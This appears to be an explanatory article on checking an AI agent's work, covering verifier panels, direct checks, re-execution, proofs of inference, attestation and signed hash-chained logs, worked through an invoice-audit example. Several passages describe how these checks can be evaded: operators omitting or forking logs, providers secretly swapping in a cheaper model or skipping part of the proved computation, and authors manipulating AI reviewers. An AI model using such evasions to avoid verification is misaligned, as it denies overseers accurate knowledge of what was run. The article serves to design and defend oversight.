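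Apple built the system mainly to keep requests private, but it also limits what the company can secretly run. A server with unlisted software would fail the device's check. If Apple listed a version that copied users' data, researchers could find the entry and examine it. Users still have to trust the chips, which Apple designs itself, so in this case the operator and the manufacturer are the same company.

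Anthropic has described a similar idea, which it calls confidential inference, for protecting its models' weights from theft and showing that users' data stays private. It called the work an early research sketch, not a planned product.

Like a proof of inference, a valid attestation doesn't show whether the listed pairs are real duplicates.

### Signed records of tool calls and sources

An agent's answer depends on what its tools return, and neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the tool results were true. A signed record can at least show who supplied them and whether anyone has changed them since. The signer calculates a signature from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a payment in the record from $1,800 to $1,300, the signature no longer matches the record.

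The protection a signature gives depends on who signs. If the agent's operator signs the log of tool calls, the operator can rewrite the log and sign it again before anyone else sees it. But if the bank signs its own export, the operator can't remove a payment without invalidating the signature. The company can then check that the model's input was the export the bank signed, which a matching replay alone can't show.

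To protect the order of the entries, the signer can link them in a chain. If $m_i$ is the $i$-th entry, its fingerprint also includes the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, m_i)$$

Here $H$ is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. If an agent makes 13 database queries and someone later changes the third, every fingerprint from the third to the thirteenth changes. Anyone who saved a copy of the last fingerprint, $h_{13}$, can tell that the log is different. If the company receives that fingerprint as soon as the run ends, the operator can't rewrite the log afterwards without the company being able to tell.

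### Omitted entries

Signatures don't reveal queries that the operator never recorded. Suppose the agent's thirteenth query turns up a second payment to a supplier, and the supplier has bribed the operator to hide it. The operator leaves the query out and signs a chain of twelve entries. Every signature is valid, and the fingerprints form an unbroken chain. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the operator assigns the numbers.

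The company can find an entry missing from the operator's log only by consulting another source that would contain it, just as auditors look for unrecorded debts in later payments. If the company's own database recorded 13 queries from the agent and the operator's log lists 12, the log is missing one. The same applies to documents. If a supplier signs a genuine statement that covers only January to November, verifying the signature gives the company no information about December.

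Missing updates are harder to notice. Suppose the company looks up the agent's signing key in a registry, a directory that links agents to their operators and keys. If a thief copies the key, the operator will ask the registry to mark it as revoked. If the registry fails to pass on the revocation, the company will still receive the old entry, which has a valid signature. Short expiry times limit the damage, since the company will reject the old entry once it expires.

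### Different versions for different people

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. It might show the company's accounts department a log in which the agent searched all twelve months. It might then show an outside auditor another log that includes an error message for December. Each log is complete and correctly signed, so neither reader can detect the problem alone. A registry could do the same by showing an agent's revoked key as valid to only some customers.

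The readers can detect this by comparing the latest fingerprints. If both logs have 13 entries but $h_{13}$ differs, the two signatures prove to anyone that the operator signed conflicting histories, but they don't show which history is true. The dishonest verifier also signed conflicting statements when it gave two opposite verdicts.

The company should therefore request the same record from several sources that obtained it separately, because three websites that copy one registry will all repeat its omissions. A public append-only log like Apple's makes comparing copies easier, since everyone can check that they see the same log. The ERC-8004 registry for agents gets a similar benefit from the Ethereum blockchain, where all participants see one shared history, though that history can still contain false entries.

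### What a useful record contains

A valid signature on a vague statement doesn't help an auditor much. Five verifiers' signatures on the list of 60 pairs prove only that they approved it. Kadaboina's Pramāṇa format is meant to give auditors something they can check against the sources.

For each pair of payments, the company could ask for a record with:

- the exact claim, such as "payments 20817 and 23344 both settled invoice 1047";
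- the sources behind it, with the relevant lines and a fingerprint of the version used;
- the kind of check, such as a database query, a person's reading or a model's judgment;
- the date of the check and the signature of whoever carried it out.

An auditor could then open the bank export, confirm that its fingerprint matches and look up the two payments. If the claim is wrong, the record shows who approved it and on what evidence.

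For some claims, signed records cover every part except the one that most needs checking. A bank can sign that it sent a supplier $1,800 on 3 March and again on 2 April, and the supplier can sign that it received both payments. If neither signed a record of which invoice each payment settled, the company still has to find the invoices to check whether it paid the same one twice.

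## Choosing and combining the methods

The table compares the four methods, with each cost relative to producing the output.

| | Majority vote | Direct check | Re-execution | Proof or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Do most verifiers judge the output right? | Does the output agree with outside evidence? | Does the same model give this output from the same input? | Did the committed model or the listed software run? |
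| What the company must trust | The verifiers' honesty and skill, and that they rarely share mistakes | The records, and whoever decided what to test | The recorded input, and whoever repeats the run | The proof software and the link between commitment and model; for attestation, the chip maker |
| Cost | One review per verifier | From almost nothing to many times the original job | From a small fraction (spot checks) to a full second run | Proof: 70–95 times the GPU time for FlashProve. Attestation: a few per cent |
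| Delay | Seconds to minutes | None for a look-up; days if a supplier has to reply | Up to the length of the original job, or until a challenge period ends | Proof: about a minute or more. Attestation: almost none |
| Typical failure | Every verifier accepts the same convincing mistake | The check leaves out something that matters | The second run repeats the first one's mistake | A valid proof accompanies a wrong answer |

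Direct checks vary most in how long they take. The rule-based checks in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents pass requirements to one another, take microseconds, while the verifier that Sun and colleagues built can take ten times as long as the agent it checks.

Customers usually can't re-run a closed model, so they need a proof or an attestation. Attestation works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Song's system reduces the amount of proving needed by checking only randomly chosen parts of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as much proving. The default can still expose a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole request, but not one that skips a smaller share of the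 work.

### An example with 1,000 invoice reports

An example with invented numbers shows how the methods combine. Suppose the company has its agent write a separate report on each of 1,000 suppliers, and 100 of the reports are wrong. On 30 of these, every verifier makes the same mistake as the agent and accepts the report. On the other 70, each of five verifiers objects 80% of the time, independently of the others.

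The majority then misses about 34 of the 100 wrong reports. Adding more verifiers of the same kind barely helps. A panel of nine would still miss about 31, and no panel, however large or strict, could miss fewer than 30.

Suppose the company adds a database check that catches 60% of errors of every kind. The check alone would miss 40 errors, more than the vote does, but together they miss about 14. The check adds a lot to the vote because it catches shared mistakes as often as any others.

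The number of missed errors therefore depends on which ones the check catches. If all 60 came from the 70 that verifiers judge independently, the vote and the check would still miss about 31. If the 60 included all 30 shared mistakes, only about two errors would go undetected. The company should write its checks for the errors that its verifiers tend to accept, such as those involving the cleaning supplier's monthly bills.

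Running the check first can save money. If the check can also confirm 60% of the correct reports, the panel has to judge only 400 reports instead of 1,000. If each verifier objects to 10% of correct reports, the panel will also mistakenly reject only about three of them instead of eight.

A proof of inference would catch none of the 100 errors if the approved model wrote every report. But if the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 200 of the reports, it couldn't produce valid proofs for them, whereas the panel would accept any that looked right. The missing proofs wouldn't show which of the 200 were wrong, so the company would have to check them in another way or have the approved model redo them. Re-running a random 5% of the reports would probably also expose the provider, since about ten of the 50 re-run reports would have come from the cheaper model.

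The next table changes how many of the 100 errors all the verifiers share. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Errors that all verifiers share | Missed by one verifier | Missed by five verifiers | Missed by one verifier and the check | Missed by five verifiers and the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 28 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 30 | 44 | 34 | 18 | 14 |
| 60 | 68 | 62 | 27 | 25 |
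| 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

If the verifiers share more than about four of the 100 errors, one verifier with the check misses fewer errors than five verifiers without it. The company should therefore usually pay for a check like this before paying for a larger panel.

The company can use errors that its staff have already confirmed to estimate how many errors its verifiers share. If all five verifiers accepted a report that staff found to be wrong, the mistake is almost certainly shared, because independent verifiers would all accept the same wrong report only about three times in 10,000.

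### A model of shared failure

Flawed evidence may mislead most verifiers without misleading all of them. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, models this with two states. In the ordinary state, each of nine voting verifiers is wrong 20% of the time. In the shared-failure state, which occurs in 10% of cases, they all rely on the same flawed evidence and each is wrong 80% of the time. Within each state, their errors are independent.

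Let $H_9(x)$ be the chance that a majority of nine is wrong when each voter is wrong with probability $x$. If $q$ is the chance of a shared failure, and $p$ and $r$ are the voters' error rates in the ordinary and shared-failure states, the majority's overall error rate is

$$(1-q)\,H_9(p) + q\,H_9(r)$$

With these numbers, it is $0.9 \times 1.96\% + 0.1 \times 98.04\%$, or 11.57%. Shared failures account for 9.8 of the 11.57 percentage points, although they occur in a tenth of the cases.

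Krishnamaneni also examines what happens when voters work in groups and each group's leader reports to a supervisor. Suppose three groups of three verifiers judge a report, and two verifiers accept it in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. If each leader passes on only the group's majority verdict, the supervisor sees two acceptances and one rejection and accepts the report, although five of the nine verifiers rejected it.

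Passing on only majorities changes the final verdict in 54 of the 512 possible combinations of votes. It raises the error rate from 1.96% to 3.02% when there are no shared failures, and from 11.57% to 12.42% when there are. The leaders can avoid these extra errors by passing on the number of acceptances instead. The supervisor still receives three messages rather than nine, and each message is only one bit longer.

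### Which votes to check first

If the company can't afford a direct check of every verdict, it should start with those most likely to be wrong. Close votes seem the obvious choice, but this depends on how misleading the flawed evidence is. Krishnamaneni's formulas give these error rates for each possible vote:

| Vote | Majority wrong if flawed evidence misleads 80% of voters | Majority wrong if it misleads 90% |
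|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

When flawed evidence misleads 90% of the voters, unanimous verdicts are less reliable than split ones. Such evidence often produces a 9–0 vote for the wrong answer, which ordinary mistakes almost never do.

Suppose the company has a direct check that is wrong 2% of the time and uses it on all the 5–4 and 6–3 votes, which make up about a quarter of the cases. If flawed evidence misleads 80% of voters, checking these votes lowers the overall error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%, while checking the same number of randomly chosen cases lowers it only to 9.06%. If flawed evidence misleads 90% of voters, checking the close votes gives an error rate of 9.98%, which is worse than the 9.41% from random checks. Checking the unanimous votes first and then the 5–4 votes gives an error rate of about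 6.7%.

A check is much less useful if it relies on the same flawed evidence as the voters. If flawed evidence misleads 80% of voters and always makes the check give the wrong answer, checking every case results in an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than not checking.

Krishnamaneni calculated these results without running any agents, so they don't show how often real panels behave either way. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, close votes were less reliable than clear ones on a panel judging computer code. But the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested on network evidence unanimously accepted all 24 altered dossiers, so a company that checked only close votes would have caught none of them.

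The company can find out which pattern its own panel follows by having staff check a sample of verdicts at each margin, including unanimous ones. Krishnamaneni recommends testing the resulting estimates on separate cases before using them to direct checks. The company should also record which documents each verifier used.

Even carefully designed evaluations often recheck only doubtful verdicts. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), three language models judged whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers. If the judges were split or unsure, one of the three judged the case again with the full paper. This happened in 34.9% of cases and reversed 2.7% of all verdicts. The procedure didn't recheck unanimous, confident verdicts, so it couldn't find mistakes that all three judges had made confidently.

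### Assigning checks by type of task

A company can also decide in advance which kind of check each task needs. *AgentCity*, published in April 2026, sorts tasks into three types according to their output:

| Type of output | Examples | Check | Assumed chance of detecting a subtle falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Sorting a list, converting a file | A program verifies a digital fingerprint or a proof | 0% |
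| Variable but measurable | Classifying text, estimating a number | Several services do the task, and enough of them must agree | 33–67% |
| Subjective | Strategic advice, a legal draft | A person approves or rejects the output | 70–90% |

The last column covers outputs in the right format but with the wrong meaning. The figure for exact outputs is zero because a false output can have a valid fingerprint. The scheme also allows a proof that the list is in the right order, and this could raise the figure.

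Nobody has yet reported a test of this rule. The detection rates are assumptions, and according to the paper's results section, experiments are still in progress. Its five-agent pilot runs examined the simulated economy the agents work in, not the three checks.

*AgentCity* also overstates how effective redundant work would be. If three honest services each have a 50% chance of noticing a manipulated output, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, and the paper counts this as detection. But under its example of a two-out-of-three rule, at least two services have to notice the problem to block the output, which happens only 50% of the time.

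A single job can include all three types of output. For the invoice agent, a program can confirm that two payments left the bank, and several models can judge whether two vaguely worded invoices describe the same service. A manager should decide whether to demand the money back from an important supplier. The company should choose a check for each claim in the report instead of one check for the whole job.

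*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out everyday office and personal tasks, combines checks in this way. Programs test exact requirements, such as whether the agent sent one reply in an email thread. Language models judge whether the agent's other changes and its final message are acceptable, usually by a majority of three verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reviewing cases where the methods disagreed also helped to reveal faults in the programs, and led to an estimate that they had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before the developers corrected them.

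### Advice and research judgment

For some outputs, no record can show whether the agent is right. Suppose the agent advises the company not to reclaim $400 from a small supplier because the relationship is worth more than the money. The bank statement can confirm the amount, but not whether the advice is good.

The company can still check the factual claims behind the advice. Zubeldia and colleagues tested this kind of checking by planting 357 errors in 30 research papers and giving the papers to AI reviewers. On astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors without tools and 91.1% when it could run code and look things up. The researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, possibly because the other models knew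 that literature better.

The choice of model mattered more than the tools. When asked simply to write a referee report on each astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the planted errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions that have no direct check, such as whether a result is new or important, because they are harder to measure.

Panels of models are attractive for such questions because they are cheap. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that two systems in which several agents review a paper cost about $0.50 per review, and a simpler system costs about one cent. Panels can also agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model and a group of experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed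 with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs, although random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

A model can also misjudge quality badly. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews written by people and by models. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen model acting as judge gave them a rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for drafts by GPT-5.2, on a scale like the one used in chess. The same model did moderately well at judging whether a review covered the expected papers. A panel of models that all prefer AI-written text would repeat this mistake, and the company might never notice, because the agent's advice is also AI-written.

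Authors may also be able to manipulate a cheap AI reviewer. *Beyond Imitation* tested this by altering rejected conference papers to influence their AI reviews. With the one-cent system, the average score that a model predicted from the reviews rose from 6.88 to 9.30.

Human experts can test a model before the company relies on it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written investment research, treats expert grading as the most reliable standard for qualities that have no objective measure. Its developers had eight experts grade a small set of reports and compared three models' grades with theirs. GPT-5 agreed with the experts most closely, so the developers used it to judge the rest. This reduces the experts' work, but the model may do worse on reports unlike those in the sample.

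*AgentCity* calls human review its most expensive check, in both delay and staff time, but gives no measured cost. An invented example shows what the company might gain by using a panel as a filter. Suppose a person needs an hour, costing $100, to review one piece of advice, and five model reviews cost $2.50 in total. The company has 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are bad. The panel makes the same errors as in the earlier example, and people recognise 90% of the bad advice they read.

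| | Total cost | Bad advice found |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | $100,000 | 90 |
| People review only what the panel rejects | about $9,900 | 59 |

The filter finds about two-thirds as much bad advice as reviewing everything, for a tenth of the cost. Reviewing everything finds another 31 cases at about $2,900 each, so it is worthwhile if the average case does more than $2,900 of harm. The company could also have people review 100 randomly chosen pieces that the panel accepted. This would cost another $10,000 and find only three or four more cases, but it would show roughly how much bad advice the panel was letting through.

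The 90% figure may be optimistic. Experts who agree with each other only 58% of the time can't all be right, and sometimes no answer is clearly right. A human reviewer can still take responsibility for the decision, unlike a panel of models.

Human review is most important for decisions that are hard to reverse. *Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland's article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, describes code-review tools that require a majority for routine decisions and unanimity for irreversible ones. Engelland warns that agreement between models can reflect shared blind spots, but later calls agreement among AI advisers a "green light" for executives. The evidence on correlated errors better supports the warning. If five models unanimously recommend ending a supplier's contract, a manager should still read the case before the company sends the notice.
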